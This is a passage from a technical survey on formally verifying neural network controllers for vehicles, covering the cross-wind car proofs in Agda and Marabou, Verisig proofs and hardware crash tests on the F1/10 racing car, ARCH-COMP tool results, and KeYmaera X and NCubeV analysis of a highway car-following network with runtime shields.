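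### Joining the network proof to the system proof

Marabou's result alone does not show that the car is safe. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues used Marabou to rule out particular commands, such as strong acceleration combined with a sharp turn, in three parking situations. However, no theorem shows that ruling out those commands prevents a collision. For the cross-wind car, the induction connects Marabou's result to safety.

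Daggitt and colleagues wrote the induction in Agda, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof written by a person. Marabou shows that this network satisfies the condition, and the Agda proof shows that any function that satisfies the condition keeps the car on the road. The Agda proof doesn't depend on the particular network, so only the 20-second Marabou check has to run again after retraining.

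This division also makes a network of this size manageable. Proof assistants use excessive memory to represent even small networks, and the 2022 paper mentions earlier proofs in another assistant, Coq, about networks of just 10 or 20 nodes. In the car proof, Agda contains only a name for the network and the property that Marabou has checked. Vehicle stores a hash of the network file, a short code that changes if the file changes. When Agda checks the proof, Vehicle compares the stored hash with the current file's hash, and the proof fails if the network has changed.

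The engineer writes the condition once, and Vehicle translates it for both tools. The translation is not trivial, because networks usually work with scaled inputs. In a second paper whose title also begins with *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) scale the readings from between −4 and 4 to between 0 and 1. The condition on the scaled readings x₀ and x₁ is that c + 16x₀ − 8x₁ lies between 2.75 and 5.25. Few engineers would notice a mistake in that formula. The unscaled form can also contain mistakes. Some listings in the 2022 paper print the range of readings as 3.25 ≤ x ≤ −3.25. No number satisfies this, so a verifier given this range would approve every network. The queries written for Marabou have the limits in the correct order.

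As of April 2025, Vehicle connected only to Marabou and Agda, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Daggitt and colleagues (2026) add three proof assistants, Rocq (the new name for Coq), Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and prove the cross-wind car safe in these and in Agda. They also treat a medical device whose neural network chooses antibiotic doses. The drug's concentration changes continuously, and the Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. This is some evidence that the approach can handle more realistic dynamics than the car's, but nobody has yet produced such a proof for a car model that includes heading and tyres.

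The 2026 paper argues that automated reachability tools would not help prove the cross-wind theorem, because their guarantees usually cover a limited time. This is plausible for the equations as written. The wind speed can grow without limit, so the enclosures of the reachable set would keep growing and never fit inside an earlier one. But the position depends only on the sum v + w, which stays bounded. If a person rewrote the model in terms of that sum, a reachability tool might find an invariant automatically.

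All four proof assistants accept the network's property as an axiom or assumption without checking Marabou's reasoning, so an error in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could make the final theorem false without any warning. The 2024 paper reports machine-checked proofs that Vehicle translates correctly for training and for Marabou, but not for the proof assistants. The Isabelle/HOL and Imandra versions also lack the link to Vehicle's stored results, so those proofs would still pass if somebody replaced the network.

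### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

The proof assumes that the network computes with exact numbers, but the computer in a car rounds the result of nearly every operation. The 2022 paper acknowledges that this compromises soundness. The 2024 paper notes that deployed networks use 4- to 32-bit numbers and calls the mismatch an open problem. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a standard language for writing queries to network verifiers, defines in Agda what a query means for a network over the real numbers. This makes clear which arithmetic a result applies to, but a proof over the real numbers still doesn't carry over to a network that rounds.

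For the cross-wind car, one can treat rounding like actuation noise. If the deployed network's output never differs from the exact output by more than 0.01, it is enough to verify the exact network with a tolerance of 1.24 instead of 1.25. The bound of 0.01 is difficult to prove, though with 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits, the true difference is probably much smaller. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so reducing the weights to 4 bits effectively produces a different network, and it makes sense to verify that network directly.

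Verifiers also round their own calculations. The 2024 paper notes that researchers have shown this rounding affects the verifiers' soundness, so a verifier could miss a real counterexample. A safety margin in the condition does not reliably protect against this, because the verifier's answer could be wrong by any amount. It is safer for the verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check in exact arithmetic. Such a checker for Marabou's proofs exists in Imandra, but Daggitt and colleagues had not connected it to Vehicle by 2026.

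## A small racing car steered from laser range readings

Unlike the cross-wind car, which exists only in equations, the F1/10 is a real racing car, one-tenth of full size. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, verified neural controllers for the F1/10 and then tested them on the car itself. The work dates from 2019, and verification tools have become faster since, but it allows a direct comparison between a proof and results on hardware. The verified networks crashed in 10 of 100 runs in a hallway that closely resembled the model, and in 36 of 100 when the hallway's shiny surfaces were uncovered.

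The network's only input comes from a LiDAR, a scanner that sends out laser rays and measures how far each travels before hitting something. The proof's weak point turned out to be its assumption that these measurements are exact.

### The car, the scanner and the walls

The car drives at constant throttle through hallways joined by right-angled right turns, and the network controls only the steering. The state consists of the position (x, y), the speed v and the heading θ. With a dot for the rate of change per second and δ for the steering angle, the published constants give

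ẋ = v·cos θ

ẏ = v·sin θ

v̇ = 1.633·(2.4 − v)

θ̇ = (v/0.45)·tan δ

Engineers call this a kinematic bicycle model because it merges each pair of wheels into one. The car approaches a top speed of 2.4 metres per second, and its axles are 0.45 metres apart. The network can steer up to 15 degrees either way, so the tightest turn has a radius of about 1.7 metres. The equations leave out tyre forces, but Ivanov and colleagues say that such models track a car reasonably well below 5 metres per second. They drove well below that speed, although the F1/10 can reach 40 miles per hour.

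The full bicycle model also has a slip angle, the angle between the car's heading and the direction in which its centre of mass moves. Ivanov and colleagues set it to zero because most verification tools cannot handle the arctangent in its formula. The simplified equations exactly describe the motion of the midpoint of the rear axle, so this shifts the point the model tracks by 22.5 centimetres. That shift is not negligible in a hallway, but they report that it did not make the model's predictions significantly worse.

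A second model predicts the LiDAR readings from the car's position and heading. If a wall is at perpendicular distance d and a ray meets it at an angle γ from the perpendicular, the reading is

d/cos γ,

up to a maximum of 5 metres. Near a turn a ray can hit any of four walls, and the model chooses among them by comparing the ray's direction with the directions of the two corners.

Both parts of this model make verification hard. Suppose a wall is 1 metre away and the heading is uncertain by 1 degree either way. The reading from a ray that meets the wall head-on varies by less than a millimetre, but at 75 degrees from the perpendicular the reading can be anything from 3.63 to 4.13 metres. If the car's position is uncertain, a ray that passes close to a corner might hit either of two walls. The verifier then has to check both cases, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the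 number of rays.

The unsafe set contains every position within 0.3 metres of a wall. The initial set is a range 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the hallway. The horizon is 7 seconds, or 70 steering commands at ten per second, which is enough time for the car to reach top speed, take one turn and get roughly halfway down the next hallway. The lack of a target set matters less here than in the overtaking example, because the car cannot stop and its tightest circle is about 3.4 metres across, so in a narrow hallway it can avoid the walls only by driving on.

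Ivanov and colleagues state no noise bounds for the proof and mention measurement noise only as something they added during training. The theorem therefore covers a car with exact LiDAR readings, exact steering and no disturbances, where only the starting position is uncertain.

### How Verisig encloses the closed loop

The proof computes reachable sets step by step, as described earlier, but each set of car states has to pass through the LiDAR model before it reaches the network. Good tools for enclosing the solutions of differential equations already existed in 2019, but they didn't directly apply to neural networks, which are not differential equations.

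The tool Verisig, which some of the same researchers had introduced in *Verisig* (2018), gets round this by turning the network into one. It relies on a property of the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that many networks apply at each unit: the sigmoid solves a simple quadratic differential equation. The racing car's networks use tanh, a rescaled sigmoid, which has the same property. To compute tanh(a) for some number a, let a variable g start at 0 and change at the rate

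ġ = a·(1 − g²)

for one unit of artificial time. At the end of that time, g equals tanh(a).

Verisig treats a whole layer of the network in the same way. It computes the weighted sum that enters each unit, lets all the g variables run for one unit of artificial time, and jumps to the next layer. The car stands still during these steps. This makes the network a hybrid system, one that alternates between continuous change and sudden jumps. The car with its LiDAR model is also a hybrid system, since each ray's formula changes abruptly when the ray moves from one wall to another. Verisig combines the two systems and passes the result to Flow*, an existing program for enclosing the reachable sets of hybrid systems.

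The rewriting is exact, but it excludes networks with ReLU units, because a function with a kink does not solve a smooth equation of this kind. Flow* also encloses the car's motion between steering commands, which the discrete-time models in the earlier cases did not do. At top speed this car travels 24 centimetres between two commands, so checking only at those moments could miss the car clipping a corner.

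### How the enclosure grows

The excess in each enclosure carries over to the next step and compounds, which can quickly make a proof fail. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) calls this compounding the wrapping effect.

Suppose that a car is at most 10 centimetres from the middle of the hallway and that each steering command removes half of its offset x:

x′ = x + u, with u = −0.5x.

The true offset halves at every step. If the tool stores only ranges, it records that x lies between −10 and 10 and that u lies between −5 and 5, but not which u belongs to which x. When it adds the two, it must include the case of a car at 10 with a command of 5, so its range for x′ is −15 to 15. The enclosure therefore grows by half at every step, although the car is converging on the middle. If the unsafe set begins 45 centimetres from the middle, the enclosure reaches it at the fourth step and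 the proof fails.

One remedy is to split the initial set into small pieces and verify each one separately. With 40 pieces, each half a centimetre wide, the proof holds until step 13, which is a small gain for 40 times the work. Sidrane and colleagues also note that splitting scales badly with the number of state variables.

A better remedy is to store the command as a function of the state. Flow* does this with Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with a remainder, an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. In the example, the tool would record u as −0.5x plus a remainder of, say, at most 0.001 centimetres. The terms in x then combine correctly to 0.5x. But the remainder is still only a range. If the tool treats it as unrelated to the state, the old remainder grows by half at each step and a new one is added to it.

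| After step | True largest offset (cm) | One range | 40 ranges | Polynomial and remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 51 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 13 | 0.001 | 1,946 | 49 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 0 | 252,512 | 6,313 | 50 |

An error of a hundredth of a millimetre added at each step therefore grows to half a metre after 25 steps, and the racing car's proof has to cover 70. The growth factor of 1.5 is specific to this example. In general, the factor depends on how strongly the steering reacts to a change in the input, so a network that steers smoothly is easier to verify than one that steers abruptly, even if both are safe.

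### Which networks passed

Ivanov and colleagues trained their networks with this in mind. Their reinforcement learning reward was 10 points for each step without a crash, minus a steering penalty of 0.05·δ², and a crash lost 100 points. The steering penalty did not apply in turns. They used two learning algorithms, DDPG and the newer TD3, which is designed to make training more stable. Each network has two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units.

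A full LiDAR scan has 1,081 rays, far too many for Verisig, so the main experiment used 12 networks that each receive 21 rays spread over 230 degrees. Verisig started with pieces of the initial set 0.5 centimetres wide and tried widths of 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres if the proof failed. The table also gives the outcomes of ten runs with the real car in each hallway. In the covered hallway, the researchers had hidden most of the reflective surfaces.

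| Training, units per layer | Network | Width of pieces | Average time per piece | Safe runs, covered hallway | Safe runs, ordinary hallway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 | 1 | 0.2 cm | 1.1 h | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG, 64 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 1.6 h | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG, 64 | 3 | not verified | – | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128 | 1 | 0.2 cm | 4.7 h | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128 | 2 | 0.2 cm | 4.5 h | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG, 128 | 3 | not verified | – | 9 | 0 |
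| TD3, 64 | 1 | 0.5 cm | 1.3 h | 8 | 9 |
| TD3, 64 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 2.2 h | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 64 | 3 | 0.5 cm | 2.4 h | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 128 | 1 | 0.5 cm | 6.4 h | 9 | 9 |
| TD3, 128 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 5.9 h | 9 | 5 |
| TD3, 128 | 3 | 0.5 cm | 3.8 h | 9 | 9 |

Ten of the 12 networks passed. For the other two, the researchers stopped the computation after 10 hours on the smallest pieces, so those results are inconclusive.

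The times are per piece, and a range of 20 centimetres contains 40 pieces of the largest size or 100 of the middle size. The first DDPG network with 128 units per layer therefore needed about 19 days of processor time, though an 80-core machine can work on many pieces at once. Analysing the network took at most a fifth of the time. The models of the car and the LiDAR took most of the rest, so speeding up only the network analysis would not have helped much.

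Four more networks received 41 or 61 rays. Only one, with 41 rays and 64 units per layer, came close to passing. Verisig finished 98 of the 100 pieces of the initial set, and the researchers stopped the last two after 24 hours each. They consider this the largest case the tool can handle, but the proof is incomplete because those two pieces cover 4 millimetres of the initial set.

The published figures differ from those in the preprint, where Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) list only seven of the 12 networks as verified. All three DDPG networks with 128 units failed in that version, and the tool crashed on one of the TD3 networks. Neither version explains the change.

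### What happened on the real car

The covered hallway had the same dimensions as the model. The car crashed there in 11 of 120 seven-second runs (about 9%). In the ordinary hallway, it crashed in 48 of 120 runs (40%).

These crashes do not contradict the theorem, because it assumes exact readings and the real scanner's readings were not exact. A ray that hits a shiny surface can bounce away instead of returning, and the scanner then registers no obstacle in that direction. A wall 1 metre away appears as at least 5 metres of open space. The network was trained to turn where the hallway opens up, so it can respond to such a gap as if it were the corner. Covering the surfaces reduced these faults but did not eliminate them, and Ivanov and colleagues attribute the remaining crashes to the faults that persisted.

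Even rays that returned normally did not match the model exactly. With the car standing still at a known position, more than 90% of them came within 5 centimetres of the model's prediction, which is good agreement for a simple model. The proof assumes an exact match, however, so the real car was outside the theorem's assumptions in every run, including the safe ones.

In the covered hallway, the ten verified networks crashed in 10 of 100 runs, and the two unverified ones in 1 of 20. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour, but these counts do not show that the verified networks were safer than the unverified ones. The runs support the weaker claim that a controller developed in this model usually works when the real readings resemble the modelled ones. The success criterion was also looser than the verified property, since a run counted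 as safe if the car did not touch a wall, even if it came closer than 0.3 metres.

They also suggest that a network which needs smaller pieces is less robust. In the ordinary hallway, networks verified with the larger pieces, of 0.5 centimetres, crashed in 26% of runs, while the others crashed in 60%. However, six of the seven networks verified with the larger pieces were trained with TD3, and all the others with DDPG. The only DDPG network verified with the larger pieces crashed in eight of ten runs, which was worse than the DDPG average. The difference may therefore come from the training algorithm rather than from anything the verifier measured.

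The table's entry for the second TD3 network with 128 units in the ordinary hallway is doubtful, because the published paper reports five safe runs and the preprint reports nine. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023), which reuses the recorded data, gives 90%, matching the preprint. If nine is right, the total in the ordinary hallway is 44 crashes instead of 48.

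The faults were easy to imitate in simulation. Ivanov and colleagues repeated their simulations with five of the 21 rays randomly missing around the turn, and the four networks they tested were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. On the real car, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten. But the researchers could not train a network that coped with the missing rays. They suggest that a network with some memory or prediction might do better, because it could account for the fact that walls do not vanish between scans.

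### Putting the reflections into the model

Four years later, Waite and colleagues, including Ivanov, included the faults in the proof. They trained one network to predict which rays the hallway would reflect, given the car's position and the ideal scan. The model sets those rays to the maximum range. A second network, the denoiser, then estimates the ideal scan and passes it to the original controller. With this setup, they verified the right-hand turn for the second TD3 network with 64 units per layer, again from a range 20 centimetres wide. The starting heading and the distance along the hallway were fixed, so the initial set is a line.

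This proof took about 2.8 years of processor time, compared with less than four days for the same controller under the assumption of perfect readings. It took longer because the prediction network's output for a ray is sometimes inconclusive, and the verifier then has to follow both possibilities. The proof needed 8,236 pieces, each about 0.02 millimetres wide on average, and nearly 3 hours for each piece.

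The new theorem's value depends on how accurately reflections are predicted. The network used in the proof predicted the entire scan correctly in 87% of cases. Larger networks reached 98% and 100%, but the researchers were looking for the largest one that Verisig could handle. They trained on all 115 recorded drives, leaving none for an independent test. In some cases, the controller's steering response to the real scan differed from its response to the predicted scan by 30 degrees, the full steering range.

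Simulated drives without the denoiser provide a partial check, because the simulated car strays somewhat from the recorded positions. For three controllers, the simulated safety rates of 88%, 92% and 98% were close to the real rates of 80%, 90% and 90%. For the fourth, the model overestimated safety, as 29% of the simulated drives were safe but none of the real ones were. Waite and colleagues did not drive the real car with the denoiser and leave that experiment to future work, so it is unknown whether the second proof predicts the car's behaviour better than the first.

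The model also assumes that reflection makes the same rays fail whenever the car is at the same position and heading. The cross-wind proof instead allowed any sensor error up to a bound. That would not work here, because a bound of 4 metres on every ray would leave the network with no information.

### What later tools have improved

Much of the progress since 2019 has been in reducing the information lost between steps. In *POLAR-Express*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) divide verification tools into two groups by what they carry from one step to the next. CORA, NNV, JuliaReach and RINO mainly compute the range of states at each step. POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0, the successor to the tool used on the racing car, use polynomials to approximate the function that maps the starting state to the current one. This usually gives tighter enclosures over long horizons or from large initial sets,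 but computing the polynomials takes a lot of computation.

POLAR-Express passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer. It accepts any continuous activation function, including ReLU, whereas Verisig 2.0 requires differentiable ones. In its developers' tests, it was faster and gave tighter enclosures than the six alternatives. Sidrane and colleagues instead replace the nonlinear parts of the car's equations with piecewise linear bounds and treat several time steps as a single problem, which preserves the relationships between states and commands from one step to the next.

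The most recent broad comparison comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition in which developers run their tools on the same problems and hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 problems. Verisig and NNV took part in earlier years but not in 2026. The table shows times in seconds for the problems closest to driving and two others that caused difficulty. A dash means the report lists no result.

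| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance behind a braking car, 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Car reaching a target set, 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Robot passing an obstacle, standard training | 412 | 135 | – | not verified |
| Robot passing an obstacle, robust training | 2.3 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height, 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | – | not verified |
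| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | not verified | – | – | not verified |

Most of these times are seconds or minutes, whereas verifying the racing car took days. But the car-like problems are also easier. The car that must reach a target starts from a patch 5 centimetres square with its heading known to 0.01 radians, and its network receives the four state variables directly. JuliaReach still had to split this initial set into 21 pieces.

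The two networks in the robot problem have the same size and the same task, which is to avoid an obstacle and be in a goal region after 6 seconds. The robust one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the standard one, for which it had to split the initial set repeatedly. Ivanov and colleagues also tried to make their controller easier to verify, by penalising sharp steering. For a team that can still retrain its controller, such changes to training may help more than a better verifier.

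Enclosures can still grow out of control. On the docking problem, the simulations look stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". JuliaReach verified the docking problem only with half the range of starting speeds, and the quadrotor problem only with an initial set one-hundredth as wide in each of six variables. CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the full quadrotor problem, although no tool did so in the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues described earlier. ARCH-COMP participants choose settings for each problem, which may explain the difference.

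The tools also do not all verify the same system. immrax models the network as updating its command continuously rather than at fixed intervals. Because of this difference, immrax finds a violation on a pendulum problem where the other three tools prove the property. A proof under continuous control could be misleading for a racing car that travels 24 centimetres between commands.

The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025. The main advance in 2026 was speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on one pendulum problem from 40 minutes to 14. Sasaki and colleagues describe the competition's networks as fairly simple, with at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. The racing car's smallest networks have 21 inputs, and none of the 12 problems contains a LiDAR model in which rays jump from wall to wall. The competition results therefore don't directly show how much faster today's tools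 would verify the F1/10, or whether they could handle a full scan.

Some researchers give up the guarantee to gain speed. In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, Fan, He and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict a car's reachable set, so that a vehicle could check its plans while driving. Their car model is more realistic than the F1/10 model because it includes mass and tyre stiffness. But the predicted set may leave out states that the car can reach, so the check can pass a plan that could end in a collision. Such a method is sound only if there is a separate proof that the predicted set contains the true one.

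## A highway car with a proof for unlimited time

The racing car's proof covers seven seconds of driving, but a motorway trip can last hours. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) prove that a car on a straight single lane never hits the car ahead, however long the trip, provided its controller's actions meet a certain condition. They then check two trained neural networks against that condition, and both fail.

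The task comes from the ABZ 2025 case study, a challenge set by a conference on formal methods. It includes a written specification, a driving simulator called highway-env and some trained networks. At each decision, the network receives the positions and speeds of the car it controls and up to four other cars. In the single-lane version, it chooses whether to brake, hold speed or accelerate.

### Control and motion in one program

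Prebet and colleagues write their model in differential dynamic logic (dL), whose programs combine ordinary instructions with differential equations and open choices. An open choice lets a variable take any value that passes a test, so one line can stand for every acceleration the other car might choose. A differential equation runs for any length of time within a stated limit, and an asterisk after a block means that the block repeats any number of times. In outline, the highway model is

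(the other car picks an acceleration; the ego controller picks an action, or skips its turn if it last acted less than τ seconds ago; both cars move)*

where τ is the longest time between two decisions of the ego controller.

For a program α and a condition φ on the state, the formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of α. Here φ is the absence of a collision. The loop can repeat any number of times, so a proof covers trips of any length. A run can also end at any instant during the motion, so the proof covers the moments between decisions, which the discrete-time overtaking model leaves out.

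As with the cross-wind car, the proof relies on an invariant. A person supplies the invariant, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks that every pass through the loop preserves it. This check took less than a minute for the car-following case. The braking strengths, the speed limit and τ remain symbols in the proof, so it covers all their permitted values.

The proof covers a control envelope rather than one controller. The envelope describes every action that a controller may take in each state, and the guarantee holds for any controller that stays within it.

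### The gap a car needs

Let g be the clear gap between the two cars, v_e the speed of the ego vehicle and v_o the speed of the other car, which is in front. The ego vehicle can always brake with a deceleration of at least b_e, and the other car never brakes harder than b_o. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. If both cars brake from now on, the ego vehicle at b_e and the other car at b_o, the gap after both have stopped is

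r = g + v_o²/(2b_o) − v_e²/(2b_e).

This number is the ego vehicle's reserve. If the cars have accelerations a_e and a_o instead, the reserve changes at the rate

ṙ = v_o(1 + a_o/b_o) − v_e(1 + a_e/b_e).

The first term is never negative, because the other car cannot brake harder than b_o. The reserve therefore shrinks by at most 1 + a_e/b_e times the distance that the ego vehicle travels. If the ego vehicle brakes at b_e or harder, the reserve does not shrink at all. If it holds some weaker braking or acceleration a until its next decision, it travels at most v_e·τ + aτ²/2, so the reserve stays positive if

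r > (1 + a/b_e)·(v_e·τ + aτ²/2).

(A car that would stop before its next decision needs a slightly different formula.) With *a* set to the maximum acceleration, this is the safe distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published mathematical model of safe driving. Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues report in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, another entry in the challenge, that the case study's specification suggests this model.

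For example, suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), b_e is 5 and b_o is 8 metres per second squared, and τ is 1 second. The ego vehicle needs 90 metres to stop, and the other car needs 56.25 metres.

| Action for the next second | Clear gap must exceed |
|---|---|
| Brake | 33.75 m |
| Hold speed | 63.75 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 98.75 m |

With a gap of 70 metres, the ego vehicle may hold its speed. Suppose it does, and the other car brakes as hard as it can at that moment. After one second, the other car has travelled 26 metres and slowed to 22 metres per second, while the ego vehicle has travelled 30 metres, so the gap is 66 metres. The ego vehicle then brakes and stops after 90 metres, the other car stops after another 30.25 metres, and 6.25 metres remain between them. If the initial gap had been 60 metres, holding speed for that second would have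 led to a crash that no later braking could prevent.

### Why the trip can be any length

The invariant consists of the states in which the gap is not negative and the reserve is positive. The envelope permits only actions that keep the reserve positive until the next decision. Braking always qualifies, so the controller always has a permitted action.

It remains to show that the cars don't touch before they stop. Suppose the gap shrank to zero while the reserve was still positive. Then v_o²/(2b_o) would exceed v_e²/(2b_e). Since b_o is at least as large as b_e in the model, the other car would be faster and the gap would be growing. The gap can therefore never fall below zero. By induction over the passes through the loop, a car that starts in the invariant never collides.

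The other car may change its acceleration at any moment, even several times between two decisions of the ego controller. The proof assumes that it stays in its lane, never reverses, keeps to the speed limit and never slows down faster than b_o. A car that hits a wall and stops within a few metres breaks the last assumption, as does a front car that runs into the car ahead of it.

A second theorem covers an ego vehicle that accelerates to avoid a collision with a car behind it. Each theorem involves only one other car, so neither covers an ego vehicle between two cars, where braking for the one in front might cause a collision with the one behind.

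The proof allows for some actuation noise, because the braking strength and reaction time may vary within their bounds during the drive, but it assumes exact sensors. In the example, if the measured speed were 1 metre per second too low for the ego vehicle and 1 metre per second too high for the other car, the gap needed for braking would be about 10 metres longer than the controller calculated. An engineer who knew the bounds on these sensor errors could add the extra distance to the condition.

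The theorem doesn't require the car to reach a target set, so a stationary car satisfies it. A very cautious rule can lead to this outcome in practice. Bombarda and colleagues tried one that brakes whenever the gap is shorter than the worst case at any speed would require. With this rule, one of the case study's networks travelled an average of 80 metres in 100 seconds, compared with 970 metres on its own. The rule made the car fall so far back that no other car was in view, and then the rule switched off. The network, which drove badly on an empty road, then slowed to a stop.

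### From the envelope to a condition on the network

A method called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates the controller's inputs to its outputs. The highway network produces three scores, one for each action, and the car takes the action with the highest score. For every state in the invariant, the formula requires the following:

- If braking has the highest score, there is no further requirement.
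- If holding speed has the highest score, r must exceed v_e·τ.
- If accelerating has the highest score, r must exceed (1 + a/b_e)·(v_e·τ + aτ²/2), where a is the car's maximum acceleration.

This is an open-loop property like the one for the cross-wind car, but it contains squared speeds and several alternative cases, while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed format. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, built the tool NCubeV to handle such conditions. It works in three stages:

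1. It encloses each nonlinear term between piecewise linear bounds.
2. It divides the inputs into regions that do not overlap, and passes a linear query for each one to an existing verifier.
3. Whenever the verifier finds a counterexample, NCubeV takes the whole surrounding region in which every ReLU unit keeps its phase. The network is linear there, so an exact solver can test the original condition using only the network's inputs as unknowns. This removes false counterexamples that the linear bounds introduced.

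The search covers every permitted input, so it ends with either a proof or a complete list of the regions where the network breaks the condition. Engineers could use this list to see where the network needs retraining or a fallback controller.

The method can also produce proofs. Teuber and colleagues applied it to eight networks that advise an aircraft when to climb or descend, with the other aircraft in level flight. It verified two of them in about 20 minutes each, but it could verify one of these only because the third stage removed false counterexamples. The other six each had between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. The largest networks the tool had handled by 2024 had 270 ReLU units.

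### The network that never crashed in testing

The first highway network had two layers of 256 units. Prebet and colleagues observed no crashes in 1,000 drives in the simulator's default traffic. They then ran NCubeV for the case of two cars, and after 3.6 hours it returned 14,917 counterexample regions.

The tool gives one representative input for each region, which the researchers could use to start a simulation. They found 538 crashes in default traffic and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. In one of the 538, the ego vehicle drives into the car ahead within a few seconds. In a second simulation from the same state, it brakes and avoids the crash.

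The number of regions depends on how finely the ReLU phases divide the input space, so it does not measure how dangerous the network is. A thousand tiny regions may contain fewer states than a single large one. As with the cross-wind car, a counterexample does not necessarily lead to a crash. In the earlier numerical example, holding speed at a gap of 60 metres would be a counterexample, but it would lead to a crash only if the car ahead braked hard.

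### Why training missed hard braking

Prebet and colleagues trace the failure to the simulated traffic. The other cars in highway-env follow the Intelligent Driver Model, developed to study congestion, and rarely brake hard. Reinforcement learning improves the average reward, so such a rare event has little influence on what the network learns. When the team made the front car brake hard and limited the ego vehicle to its weakest guaranteed braking, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 drives, all of which started inside the invariant.

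The training had other gaps. The simulator always gave the ego vehicle full braking power, although the specification permits less. It also seems to have started drives from only a small part of the permitted states, which would explain how the network could pass 1,000 tests in default traffic and still crash in the same traffic when started from the states that NCubeV found.

Teuber and colleagues had seen something similar with a network that steered an airship through random wind. The network performed very well on average, but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space because it could not handle unlikely gusts.

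To train a second highway network, Prebet and colleagues started 80% of drives inside the invariant and gave a car a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop at each decision. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 units, to make verification easier, and assumed that both cars always brake at exactly 5 metres per second squared. This network had no crashes in 1,000 drives behind a car that braked hard. The improvement fits their diagnosis, although they changed several things at once.

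NCubeV still found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 with hard braking. These counts are higher than for the first network, but the second wasn't necessarily worse, because this search covered two to five cars instead of two. The crashes show that 1,000 clean test drives are weak evidence about the worst case, even when the tests include the dangerous event.

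### Two ways to override the network

The first network can still drive safely if a shield checks its actions while it drives. Prebet and colleagues tried two shields, both using the condition from the proof. VeriPhy allows the network's action if it meets the condition and otherwise brakes. Justified Speculative Control removes every action that breaks the condition and takes the remaining action that the network scores highest. If the network scores acceleration highest but the gap is too short for it, Justified Speculative Control can hold speed where VeriPhy would brake.

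The table gives the average reward per drive and the share of 1,000 drives that ended in a crash.

| Front car | Network alone | VeriPhy | Justified Speculative Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default traffic | 17.63, 0% | 16.72, 0% | 17.63, 0% |
| Brakes hard | 5.44, 99.6% | 16.47, 0% | 16.47, 0% |

In default traffic, the monitor reduced the reward by about 5%, while the other shield did not measurably reduce it. The difference probably comes from cases where holding speed was safe. Justified Speculative Control chose to hold speed in 6.3% of time steps, and VeriPhy never did.

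Engineers can also use Justified Speculative Control during training, so that the network explores only safe actions. The table shows only its effect on an already trained network. A network trained behind a shield might never learn what to do without it, because it would never experience the results of an unsafe action.

A shield does not verify the network itself, so its guarantee would be the same for a network with random weights. Bombarda and colleagues came close to testing this by including networks trained with rewards for causing collisions. On a single lane, one such network crashed in all 100 drives without an enforcer, but never crashed under any of three rule-based enforcers, each of which replaced at least half of its actions. The study's formal check is narrower than the dL proof because it establishes that the software brakes when the gap is below the safe distance, but not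 that braking then prevents a collision.

The network's quality still affects how often the shield intervenes and how well the car drives. Verifying the network itself is harder, but a verified network could drive without a monitor. This approach would also suit tasks that have no obvious fallback action.

### Where the simulator departs from the model

The networks that came with the case study do not control the car in the way the specification describes. In the specification, the brake action always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's configuration it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller drives the car towards that target. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, braking lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car speeds up. The dL proof gives no useful guarantee for such a network, so Prebet and colleagues trained their own with direct control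 of acceleration.

The researchers found another difference between the model and the simulator when they replayed the second network's crashes with the ego vehicle braking from the start. By the theorem, this should have prevented every crash, but 181 remained in default traffic and 40 with hard braking. They remained because the model treats motion as continuous, whereas highway-env advances it in short steps. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared from 30 metres per second stops after 90 metres, but a program that takes ten steps per second and uses the speed at the start of each calculates 91.5 metres. With finer steps, the crashes they examined from these replays disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network itself still occurred.

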